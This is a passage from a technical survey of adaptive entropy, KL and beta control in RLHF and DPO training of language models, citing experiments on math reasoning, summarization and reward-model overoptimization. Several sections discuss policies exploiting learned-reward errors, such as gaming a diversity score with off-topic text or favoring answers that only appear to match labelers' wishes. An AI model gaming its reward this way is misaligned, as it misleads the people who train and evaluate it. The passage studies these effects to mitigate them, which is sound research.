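where T is the maximum response length, V the vocabulary size and M the number of optimal responses. It grows with longer responses and larger vocabularies, and shrinks when many responses are optimal. In a synthetic problem with 100,000 possible actions, an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

Shen's method, AEnt, therefore computes entropy over only the more likely tokens at each position, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. It then keeps this clamped entropy within a range instead of above a floor:

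- below the range, α rises by η times the shortfall
- above the range, α falls by η times the excess
- within the range, α stays the same

The code also keeps α between a minimum and a maximum.

Shen tested AEnt on two models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Math was trained on 7,500 competition problems with an entropy range of 0.15 to 0.24 nats, and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model was trained on 40,000 problems with a range of 0.35 to 0.62 nats. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the first model averaged 46.8% with AEnt, 45.0% with plain GRPO and 45.2% with GRPO plus a fixed entropy bonus. The second averaged 64.4% with AEnt, 61.6% with plain GRPO and 62.5% with the fixed bonus.

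An ablation suggests that clamping, not the adaptive coefficient, produced most of this gain in accuracy. When Shen kept the clamped entropy but fixed α, the test scores were similar. Without the adaptive coefficient, though, entropy rose sharply partway through training, which made responses longer and more repetitive but did not improve the scores.

A fixed entropy bonus has one setting, while AEnt has eight: the two ends of the range, the share of tokens to leave out, the starting α, its step size, its minimum and maximum, and the epoch in which adjustment begins. All eight differed between the two experiments. The step size was 20 times smaller for the DeepSeek model, and the maximum α was nine times smaller.

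### A target relative to the starting entropy

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, tried to make the target transferable. They noticed that entropy at the start of training varies a lot with the base model, the data and the sampling temperature, so a target such as 0.2 nats can be a large reduction in one run and a small one in another. Their method, adaptive entropy regularization (AER), measures entropy in the first training step and sets the target to a fraction τ of it, normally 0.4. The global coefficient then follows

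α_{t+1} = max( 0, α_t + η · sign(H̄ − H_t) )

The coefficient α moves by the same amount whether entropy is slightly or far below the target. This limits the effect of a noisy measurement, but α keeps taking full steps up and down even when entropy is near the target.

AER also limits the bonus to difficult problems. Each problem's coefficient is α · (0.2 − g)/0.2, where g is the share of sampled answers that are correct, or zero when g is above 0.2. A problem the model solves 10% of the time gets half the full bonus. This allocation is based on a preliminary test with fixed coefficients, in which a stronger bonus improved accuracy on hard competition problems but reduced it on easy grade-school ones.

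On four mathematics benchmarks, AER raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base from 46.0% with plain GRPO to 55.4%. The best competing method, which limits the updates that reduce entropy most, reached 55.0%. The chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose from 66.0% to 76.0%.

This ablation favors adaptation more than Shen's does. A tuned fixed coefficient averaged 48.8%. The adaptive coefficient and relative target together averaged 53.5%, and difficulty weighting without them averaged 53.7%. Each change added almost five points, and using both added less than two more.

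A τ of 0.4 gave the best results, and 0.5 and 0.6 came close. Accuracy fell when τ was 0.3 or lower, or above 0.8. The default settings also worked without retuning on another dataset and on Qwen2.5-7B. This is better evidence of transfer than there is for AEnt, though the models and tasks were all quite similar.

Jin and colleagues got good results with a much higher target. They used an earlier rule from the Skywork Open Reasoner project, which applies an entropy bonus only while entropy is below a threshold and changes the bonus's coefficient in fixed steps. When they set the threshold to the model's entropy before training, equivalent to a τ of 1, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition kept rising and overtook that of a run whose entropy had collapsed.

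They also found that entropy was a poor guide to performance. Its rank correlation with average accuracy during training was 0.42 on AIME 2024, 0.05 on AIME 2025 and −0.89 on a coding benchmark. If accuracy can rise or fall with entropy depending on the task, no single entropy target will suit a general-purpose model.

### Proportional-integral control in EntroPIC

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, control entropy without an entropy bonus. In training with right-or-wrong rewards, reinforcing correct responses tends to lower entropy, and discouraging incorrect ones tends to raise it. Their method multiplies the loss on correct responses by 1 + w and the loss on incorrect ones by 1 − w, with

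w_t = K_P · (H_t − H̄) + K_I · (sum of earlier errors H_k − H̄)

The target H̄ was 0.1 nats per token, K_P was 1 and K_I was 0.01. If entropy drops to 0.05, the proportional term sets w to −0.05, so correct responses get a weight of 0.95 and incorrect ones 1.05. If the shortfall lasts for 100 steps, the accumulated error doubles the correction. The code reweights only tokens with probability above 95%, because these had the largest effect on entropy in the researchers' tests. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, w can be negative, so the rule can correct entropy in both directions.

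Training keeps lowering entropy, and, as with β, a proportional term can sustain a correction only while entropy is off target. If holding entropy at a target of 0.1 required a w of −0.08, the proportional term alone would let entropy settle at 0.02. A term based on the accumulated error can keep w at −0.08 with entropy back at its target.

Yang and colleagues prove that proportional control leaves such an error when training reuses responses from an older copy of the policy, and that adding the integral term removes it. In that setting, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 49.3% on six mathematics benchmarks with plain GRPO, 52.2% with proportional control and 54.7% with both terms.

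The EntroPIC paper proves that proportional control is enough when every update uses fresh responses. But plain GRPO lost entropy in its experiments even with fresh responses, so something probably pushes entropy down steadily in that setting too. With fresh responses, GRPO averaged 55.2%, the Skywork rule 56.9% and EntroPIC 58.7%. The Skywork rule only enforces a floor on entropy, and it left entropy above the target.

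Yang and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to choose the target entropy for each model and task, and that the method may add little where entropy is already stable.

| Method | Model | Plain GRPO | Fixed entropy bonus | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEnt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| AEnt | DeepSeek-R1-distilled 1.5B | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| AER | Qwen3-4B | 43.9% | – | 51.1% |
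| AER | Qwen3-8B | 46.0% | 48.8% | 55.4% |
| EntroPIC, fresh responses | Qwen3-8B | 55.2% | – | 58.7% |
| EntroPIC, reused responses | Qwen3-8B | 49.3% | – | 54.7% |

The three studies used different training data and benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Every experiment in the table used math problems whose answers a program can check. Exploration is fairly safe when the reward depends on this check, because an unusual response gets no reward unless its answer is correct. With a learned preference reward, a policy that explores more may also find more of the reward model's errors.

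### Entropy without a reference policy

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, whose Pythia runs took increasingly large steps without a KL penalty, also tests entropy bonuses with a learned reward. Çağatan and Akgün trained the models to summarize Reddit posts, with a bonus of −(α/|y|) · log π(y|x). Dividing by the response length |y| stops the policy from getting a larger bonus just by writing more. GPT-4o-mini compared their summaries with reference summaries.

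At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which worked well with a KL penalty, models of all three sizes quickly overoptimized at every entropy coefficient. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably and improved on its starting point, but it did about as well with a coefficient of zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized at all six coefficients, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and never beat its starting point. Making PPO's clipping range as small as 10⁻⁴ did not prevent this.

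Unlike a KL penalty, the bonus has no reference to pull a drifting policy back to. It grows whenever the policy's responses become less probable, whether or not they are sensible. For a prompt with N possible responses,

H(π) = log N − KL(π ‖ uniform)

so an entropy floor is a KL budget measured from the uniform distribution, which for a language model means random strings of tokens. Entropy also can't detect some large movements. If the reference policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and training swaps them, entropy stays at 0.33 nats while the KL divergence from the reference rises from zero to 1.76.

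These experiments used fixed coefficients, but an adaptive one would probably not have helped. The entropy bonus fell in the stable runs and rose in the ones that overoptimized. In those failing runs, a rule with an entropy floor would have found entropy well above the floor and lowered α toward zero, leaving the policy unrestrained. A rule that also limits entropy from above would at least have responded to the rise. When Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the bonus to penalize entropy, the smallest model stopped overoptimizing with a coefficient of 10⁻⁶, but no coefficient they tried gave the 2.8-billion-parameter model a stable improvement.

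A KL budget that is safe for one model may be too large for another. In the runs without a reference penalty, KL grew steadily in the smallest and largest models without immediate collapse, while similar levels in the 2.8-billion-parameter model came with severe overoptimization. But each configuration had only one run, and the middle size unexpectedly did worst, so part of the difference could be chance.

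An entropy floor therefore can't replace a KL budget when the reward is learned. A developer could use both, with a separate multiplier for each, but none of the experiments above tested this combination with a preference reward.

### Maximizing diversity above a reward floor

Training can also reverse the roles of reward and diversity, maximizing diversity while keeping reward close to its best possible value. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) trained a set of policies for simulated robots to behave as differently as possible, subject to each one earning at least a chosen fraction of the best reward, such as 90%.

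The method describes each policy by the average positions and velocities of the robot's joints, and measures diversity as the distance from each policy to its nearest neighbor in the set. One policy maximizes only the task reward, and its performance is the running estimate of the best reward. Every other policy has its own multiplier on the task reward. The multiplier rises when that policy's reward is below the required fraction of the estimate and falls when it is above, leaving more weight on diversity.

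With a reward requirement of 90% and ten policies, a simulated walker learned to stand on both legs, on either leg and while stamping its feet. Lowering the requirement allowed more diversity, and policies reached roughly the same reward level whatever the size of the set. When the researchers instead used fixed weights on reward and diversity, varying the weight made the results jump from high diversity with little reward to high reward with little diversity. They also tested SMERL, which adds a diversity bonus only while a policy meets its reward requirement. The bonus needed tuning, and the best value for ten policies produced no diversity in sets of other sizes.

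When the researchers substantially changed the robot or its environment, the best of the ten diverse policies received 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a single policy trained only for reward.

A requirement of 90% of the best achievable reward depends on where the reward's zero is, though not on its units. This is a problem for a learned reward, because its zero is arbitrary. If the best achievable reward is 2, the requirement is 1.8. After adding 10 to every score, the best reward is 12 and the requirement is 10.8, which is only 0.8 on the original scale. A developer could avoid this by requiring 90% of the best achievable improvement over the reference policy.

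*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) applies the reversed problem to language models, maximizing entropy subject to a minimum quality. It also shows that reversing the roles makes no difference when the other quantity is KL divergence. Minimizing KL subject to a minimum expected reward gives the same exponential policy as RLHF, with a multiplier of 1/β. In the earlier two-response example, requiring an expected reward of 0.72 gives the same policy as a budget of 0.1 nats. Maximizing entropy gives a different policy, but nothing keeps that policy close to the reference, so its quality depends entirely on how well the reward model judges unfamiliar text.

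### Diversity constraints in preference training

Very little work explicitly constrains the diversity of preference-trained language models. The closest methods encourage diversity with thresholds, fixed weights or the choice of training data, and none learns a multiplier to keep semantic diversity above a specified minimum.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) comes nearest to measuring the right quantity. It generates six responses to each prompt, one per mode, and rewards each response for its semantic distance from the nearest alternative. A response gets this reward only if its quality passes a threshold set for that prompt, much as SMERL withholds its bonus from policies whose return is too low. Without the threshold, a model could increase its diversity score by going off topic or writing malformed text. The method also penalizes such tricks.

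*Diverse Preference Optimization* changes how training pairs are selected. It uses the most diverse response above a quality threshold as the preferred one and the least diverse response below a threshold as the rejected one, rather than the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. At any given level of quality, its models were more diverse than those from the other methods tested. But the thresholds determine only which pairs the model trains on, so the developer doesn't know how diverse the model will be until after training.

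A feedback rule could use the distance score from *Forty Shades of Blue* directly, raising the weight on diversity whenever the batch average fell below a floor. This would require several responses per prompt, which GRPO already generates. Choosing the floor would be harder than choosing a token entropy target, because a factual question may have only one good answer while a request for a story has many. If the floor applied to the average across both kinds of prompt, the model could meet it by varying only its stories, or by giving different answers to questions that have only one good answer.

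## Offline preference optimization, where β is not a budget

A feedback rule for KL needs new responses from the policy throughout training, but direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of labeled response pairs and generates none. The β in its loss comes from the same penalized objective as in RLHF, but it limits drift much less directly.

### Where β enters the loss

The derivation starts from the optimal policy π_β, which multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β) and divides by Z_β(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

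r(x, y) = β · log( π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z_β(x)

Nobody can compute Z_β(x) for a language model. But the loss for training a reward model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z_β(x) cancels. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in place of π_β and inserts the result into that loss:

−log σ( β · m )

m = log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

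Here m is the log-ratio margin, which is how much training has raised the log odds of the preferred response y_w over the rejected response y_l. It is zero at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy.

Suppose labelers would choose y_w 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If the dataset had many labels for this pair in that ratio, the loss would be lowest at m = 1/β, which is 10 nats when β is 0.1 and 2 nats when β is 0.5. The RLHF optimum has the same margins. But preference datasets usually have only one label per pair, and with only one label the loss keeps falling as m grows, for any β.

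With one label, β determines only how strongly the loss pushes the margin up and how soon the push fades. The gradient with respect to m has size β · σ(−βm):

| β | Gradient at m = 0 | Gradient at m = 10 | Margin at which the gradient is a fifth of its initial size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 22.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.003 | 4.4 |

Raising β increases the gradient on a pair while βm is below about 1.28 and reduces it above that, so the gradient starts larger but fades sooner. In RLHF, by contrast, a higher β always strengthens the pull toward the reference policy.

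### What the loss leaves out

A policy can reach a margin of 10 by making the preferred response more likely, or by cutting the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and that of the rejected response by 15. In the second case, the lost probability moves to responses outside the pair, and the loss on this pair does not depend on which responses gain it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) illustrates this with one prompt, three possible responses and two labels that rank the first two responses in opposite orders. If the reference policy gives these two responses equal probabilities, every policy that does the same minimizes the loss, no matter how much probability it gives the third.

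For example, suppose the reference policy assigns three responses probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. A policy that assigns them 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 has exactly the same DPO loss as the reference policy at any β, although its KL divergence from the reference is 3.74 nats. In RLHF, almost every sample from that policy would be the third response and incur a penalty of 3.9β.

This also happened in a small recurrent network. Rafailov and colleagues trained it on a single preference between two sequences of actions, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. With each loss, the network moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data, while both sequences in the pair became less likely.

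### Drift and quality in the 2024 experiments

The same study trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using the three losses and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. The researchers call the β settings "KL budgets", but the training did not enforce a limit on KL.

With all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell, much like overoptimization in RLHF. In the runs that drifted furthest, the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. After that, KL kept growing and the summaries got worse. The constant β in these runs did not stop the policy at the best amount of drift.

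The same β also produced different amounts of drift in different models. The smallest model reached much higher KL than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO reached lower KL than DPO at the same β, and the largest model showed little or no overoptimization when trained with IPO. A likely reason is that IPO penalizes (βm − 1)², so even a pair with one label has a finite target margin of 1/β.

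Among models of the same size, the usual training metrics (the loss and how accurately the policy's log-ratios ranked the pairs) did not predict the win rate. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and quality but did not prevent the decline.

In these experiments, summaries were better when the probability of the preferred responses fell moderately but worse when it fell a lot, so a fall was not a simple warning sign either. Developers usually train the reference policy on those same responses, so their average log-ratio approximates the negative of the forward KL and has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference.

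These models are small by current standards, so the KL values at which they peaked don't predict where newer models will peak. But the causes, single labels and unsampled responses, do not depend on model size.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods agree only under a condition on the reference policy. If ℓ is the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, the RLHF optimum satisfies

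ℓ* = ℓ_ref + (reward gap)/β

Suppose ℓ_ref is −10, the reward gap is 0.5 and β is 0.1. Then ℓ* is −5, so the best policy under the penalty still makes the rejected response about 150 times as likely as the preferred one. But the DPO loss keeps pushing ℓ upward. Yang and colleagues conclude that the objectives are equivalent only if ℓ* is positive for every pair. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a β of 0.1, 45.5% of pairs did not meet this condition.

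The sign of ℓ* matters less than this suggests. Whatever the sign, the DPO loss would be lowest at ℓ* if the dataset had labels in their true proportions, and it has no finite minimum with one label per pair. The condition therefore identifies pairs that the two optima rank differently, but the optima can differ on the other pairs too.

Length probably explains part of the 45.5%, because a longer response usually has a much lower total probability under any model. The standard deviation of ℓ_ref was 46.69 nats, while the reward term averaged only 0.20.

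Experiments by Yang and colleagues show that DPO depends on a good reference policy. When they fine-tuned the reference on rejected responses from 20% of the dataset, DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark. Their method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), reached 27.6% from the same reference.

CPO requires the preferred response to gain an extra margin, whose size depends on a coefficient γ. In a test with the ordinary reference, CPO's win rate was 31% to 34% for γ between 0.2 and 0.4, but about 26% for smaller values. The margin is meant to correct the ranking of stored pairs. It does not limit KL, and the developer still chooses β by hand.

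### Changing β with the quality of the data

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) observe in *β-DPO* that the best β depends on the preference pairs. When the two responses were close in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected responses with much weaker ones, a higher β helped.

Their rule uses M, the log-ratio margin multiplied by a baseline coefficient β₀, usually 0.1. For each batch,

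β = β₀ · ( 1 + α · (average M in the batch − M₀) )

where α is between 0 and 1 and M₀ is a moving average of M over earlier batches. If α is 0.5, M₀ is 1 and the batch averages 1.5, β rises from 0.1 to 0.125. The method also keeps only 80% of each batch, favoring pairs with M close to M₀, so that mislabeled or trivial pairs have less influence.

GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data:

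| Model | DPO | Adaptive β only | Filtering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 26.2% | 27.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.8% | 43.5% | – | 48.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 51.5% | 55.2% | 53.4% | 57.1% |

Filtering accounts for more of the gain than adaptive β in the smallest model and less in the largest. Setting β separately for each pair was less reliable. On a mixture in which 40% of the pairs had a weak rejected response, the result was 35% with the batch rule, 29% with a fixed β and 17% with a per-pair β.

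β-DPO has no KL target, and its rule would not slow a steady drift. If the margins on all pairs grow together, M₀ grows with them and β stays near β₀.

### Adjusting β pair by pair

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, found a per-pair rule that worked better. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates whether a slightly different β would separate the two responses more clearly:

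1. Approximate the policy that training would have produced with a lower coefficient, β/(1 + ε), by moving the current model's logits a fraction ε further from the reference model's.
2. Approximate the policy for a higher coefficient, β/(1 − ε), by moving the logits the same fraction back toward the reference.
3. If the log odds of the preferred response rise steadily from the higher-β policy to the lower-β one, use the lower β for this pair. If they fall steadily, use the higher β. Otherwise leave β unchanged.
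4. Start the next batch from the average of the coefficients just used.

DPO already computes both sets of logits, so the method needs no additional passes through either model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 43.4% for β-DPO. The figures for the other methods came from earlier papers rather than new runs.

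ε-DPO and β-DPO tend to make opposite choices. β-DPO raises β when margins are large, in order to update cautiously on easy pairs. The pairs for which ε-DPO raises β have smaller margins on average, and Lee and colleagues say this strengthens the training signal on confusing examples. Both descriptions fit the gradient formula, because a higher β gives a small margin a stronger push and makes the push on a large one fade sooner. Since both methods beat a fixed β, their results don't establish which pairs need a higher one.

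Lee and colleagues measured KL when they trained Gemma-2-2B with β values from 0.01 to 0.5 and compared ε-DPO with TR-DPO, which moves the reference policy toward the current one during training. ε-DPO achieved better win rates at the same KL. This is evidence of an efficient trade-off, but its rule for adjusting β sets no KL budget. With ε at 0.01, if every pair favored the lower coefficient for 100 batches, β would fall to 37% of its starting value, however far the policy had already drifted.

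### DualLoop-DPO and its KL target

DualLoop-DPO, which Chai proposed, is the only one of these adaptive methods with a stated KL target. Its fast loop raises β on batches where the model is uncertain, as measured by the batch entropy H:

β_total = β_base · (1 + 4H)

Its slow loop adjusts the baseline using a moving average of KL, with a target of 0.04:

β_base ← β_base · exp( 0.01 · (average KL − 0.04)/0.04 )

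The code makes no adjustment when KL is within 10% of the target and keeps the baseline between 0.05 and 2. The loops work at different speeds. An H of 0.5 triples β immediately, while a KL of twice the target raises the baseline by only 1% per step.

The slow loop raises β when KL is too high, but in Chai's own account of DPO, a high β amplifies updates and causes drift. If that account is right, the loop would make the drift worse. The gradient formula suggests that this could happen early in training, when margins are small, and that a higher β would restrain the policy later. The runs lasted only 120 steps on about 300 pairs, so many margins may still have been small.

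Chai does not report the KL that the runs reached, or whether the code measured it on new or stored responses, so there is no evidence that the method enforces its target.

In the reported results, two language models acting as judges preferred the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way to those of a model trained with the best fixed β in 86.3% of comparisons. Removing the fast loop lowered this rate to 80%, and removing the KL smoothing lowered it to 78%.

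Other results make the size of the advantage doubtful. DualLoop-DPO beat the untrained model in 87% of comparisons, but in an earlier test on 50 prompts, the fixed β had beaten the untrained model in 92% according to one judge and 84% according to the other, so the two methods look about equally good. The judges also disagreed about how often DualLoop-DPO beat β-DPO, with one finding 91.3% and the other 63.8%. On safety prompts, DualLoop-DPO won only 30.5% of comparisons with the untrained model. All training used one random seed.

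### Solving for the multiplier before training

Offline data can serve a constraint more directly. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* finds the multiplier from samples of the reference policy and then trains the model once. Its constraint requires the average safety score to exceed the reference policy's by a margin b, while β stays fixed. For a multiplier λ, the dual function is

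D(λ) = β · E_x log E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp( (r + λh)/β ) ]

where h is a response's safety score minus the reference average and minus b. The inner average is over reference responses, so the code can generate and score them once and then find the λ that minimizes D. After that, it trains the model on the combined reward, r plus λ times the safety score.

Suppose a prompt has two responses that are equally likely before training. The unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a safety score of 0, and the safe one has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 1. With β at 1 and no constraint, the best policy gives the safe response a probability of 0.27. If the average safety score must rise by 0.2 from its initial 0.5, that probability has to be 0.7. The dual is lowest at a λ of 1.85, which gives the safe response a combined reward of 1.85 and the unsafe one a combined reward of 1. Ordinary training on this combined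 reward gives the safe response the required probability of 0.7.

In the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model generated 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers solved the dual for eight safety margins, used each resulting multiplier to label a set of response pairs, and trained a model on each set with DPO. The measured safety improvements were close to the predicted ones.

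This method needs less computation because it searches for λ without using the language model. Dual ascent updates the policy after every change in λ, whereas this method only reweights stored scores for each trial value, and the developer can reuse those scores for other values of β and b. A variant without reward models needs more training because it first runs DPO separately for helpfulness and for safety, then uses the resulting models' log-ratios as scores.

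### How reward errors affect the constraint

A multiplier solved in advance is accurate only if the scores used to compute it are accurate. If the true safety gap in the example were 0.8 instead of 1, the trained policy would raise true safety by 0.16 and miss the requirement by 0.04. *One-Shot Safety Alignment* proves that the shortfall is at most proportional to the error in the safety model, and that the loss in the main objective is at most proportional to the error in the reward model. It measures both errors on pairs of responses from the reference policy, so the constants in these bounds have to account for a trained policy that favors responses the reference policy rarely gives.

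Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, separate this error from that of the optimization. They maximize one group's reward, minus a KL penalty with fixed weight, while keeping another group's average reward above a minimum. If the estimate of the constrained reward is never wrong by more than ε₂, then after T steps on the dual the violation is at most

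ε₂ + C/(T + 1)

where C depends on the range of the estimated reward, the KL weight and the largest multiplier considered. With ε₂ at 0.1 and C at 10, the bound is 0.2 after 99 steps and 0.11 after 999, and no amount of further optimization brings it below 0.1. Only more or better preference data can do that. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many.

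Latham and Moharrami also give a conservative version that raises the required minimum by ε₂. Whenever the error estimate holds, the resulting policy satisfies the true constraint, but it does somewhat worse on the main objective. If the algorithm can't find a policy that meets the raised minimum, it stops without returning one.

Their minimum is absolute, so it depends on the arbitrary zero point of a learned reward. The one-shot method avoids this by requiring an improvement over the reference policy.

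The proofs assume that reward is linear in known features and that the algorithm can compute exact averages under each policy. Computing exact averages is realistic for a short list of candidate responses but not for free text, so the test on about 74,000 safety comparisons reweighted two stored responses per prompt instead of training a language model. It maximized safety subject to a minimum helpfulness score, and the estimated violation of that minimum fell from 0.239 to 0.0006. Both figures come from the learned rewards, so they show that the solver worked but not that people would find the answers helpful enough.

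A developer could find β for a KL budget in the same way, by minimizing g(β) on scored reference responses before training. Both papers instead fix the KL weight in advance. Reward errors would matter less for the KL constraint, because the divergence of π_β depends only on the learned reward. With a bad learned reward, the policy would diverge without improving on the true reward, but it would still stay within the budget.

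As with MPO, reweighting sampled responses would work only for small budgets, here at most 4.9 nats with 128 responses per prompt. The resulting β would also be correct only if the trained policy reaches π_β. A DPO run with that β might stop short of π_β or move past it, so the developer would still have to sample responses from the trained model to measure its KL.

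## Choosing the size of the budget

A feedback rule can hold a policy's divergence at 5 nats or at 50, and may track either target equally well. Because the rule uses only the measured divergence, it can't determine which policy gives better answers. To choose between them, a developer needs some measure of true quality at different levels of divergence.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes with divergence. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses that the large model had labeled. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the small models and scored the results with the large one, whose score was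 the gold score.

They optimized with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, without changing the policy's parameters.

Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence that needs no measurement. Rank all the possible responses to a prompt by learned reward, and let u be the share of the reference policy's probability that lies below a given response. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its density is n·u^(n−1), and the average of log u is −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore

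E[ log( n·u^(n−1) ) ] = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. The derivation assumes that no response comes up twice. When responses repeat, the true divergence is lower, so the formula is an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, the best of four has a divergence of 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. The gold scores then followed these curves:

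best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ for each method. Roughly, a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly errors in the reward model reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small divergences.

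The policies and reward models are old and small, so the constants fitted to them are of little use today, but the shape of the curve has held up better. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits win rates for DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, so a budget at the peak of the average curve will be too large for some prompts and too small for others. For example, when the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, which scored 0.55.

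### Where the curves peak

The best budget is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, this means a − 2b·d = 0, so

d = a/(2b)

For reinforcement learning, it means a − b·log d − b = 0, so

d = exp( a/b − 1 )

As an example with invented constants, let a be 0.6 and b be 0.15 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score peaks at 0.6 when d is 2, which is a KL of 4 nats, or about 147 samples per prompt. For reinforcement learning, let a be 0.3 and b be 0.1. The gold score then peaks at 0.74 when d is e², or about 7.4, which is a KL of 55 nats.

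The location of the second peak is very sensitive to b. If b were 0.11, the best budget would be 32 nats, and if b were 0.09, it would be 106. No developer will know b that precisely. Fortunately, the curve is fairly flat near its peak. If d is c times its best value, the policy keeps a fraction c(1 − log c) of the best possible gain under reinforcement learning and c(2 − c) under best-of-n sampling, whatever the constants are:

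| KL relative to the best budget | Gain kept, reinforcement learning | Gain kept, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

A budget that is too large reduces the gain more than one that is too small by the same factor, so a developer who is unsure should choose the lower value. Precise control also matters less than readers of the literature on feedback rules might expect. In the earlier simulation, dual ascent overshot a budget of 6 nats and reached 8. If 6 nats were the best budget, a policy at 8 would lose only about 1% of the gain.

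These figures treat the gold score as true quality. Gao and colleagues point out that real labelers also make errors, for example by choosing answers that only appear to match what they want. The experiments leave out this source of overoptimization, so true quality could peak earlier with human labels.

### A penalty that worked like early stopping

Most of these experiments used no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues also tried a range of fixed penalties, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made KL level off sooner, and the gold score settled at the matching point on the same curve. They compare this to early stopping. At a given KL, the penalty raised the learned reward but not the gold score, so it widened the gap between them.

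If this result holds generally, a controller won't produce a better model than an unpenalized run stopped at the same KL, but it would still have practical uses. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run can pass its best point between two widely spaced checkpoints. A controller also lets researchers match KL across many runs, or keep training for another reason, such as improving a second reward, without further drift.

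There is little reason to keep training a policy long after it reaches its KL budget. Further training at a constant KL mainly increases the learned reward per nat, which did not raise the gold score in this experiment. Kwa and colleagues argue that it could even do harm if the reward errors are heavy-tailed.

The early-stopping result comes from one pair of model sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's limit on each update also slows drift from the starting model. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

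Other training methods can change the curve. Dai and colleagues restricted the policy to supported tokens, which avoided overoptimization at divergences where training with a KL penalty had begun to fail. A controller selects a point on the curve that a training method produces, so when that curve peaks too low, the developer needs a different method or a better reward model.

### How much drift the preference data can support

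A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimization. Gao and colleagues confirmed this but found no clean formula for it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not raise it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a formula from a simplified model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and any given prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. If the developer has M comparisons and the policy's KL is at most K, the average gain in gold reward is at most

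σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

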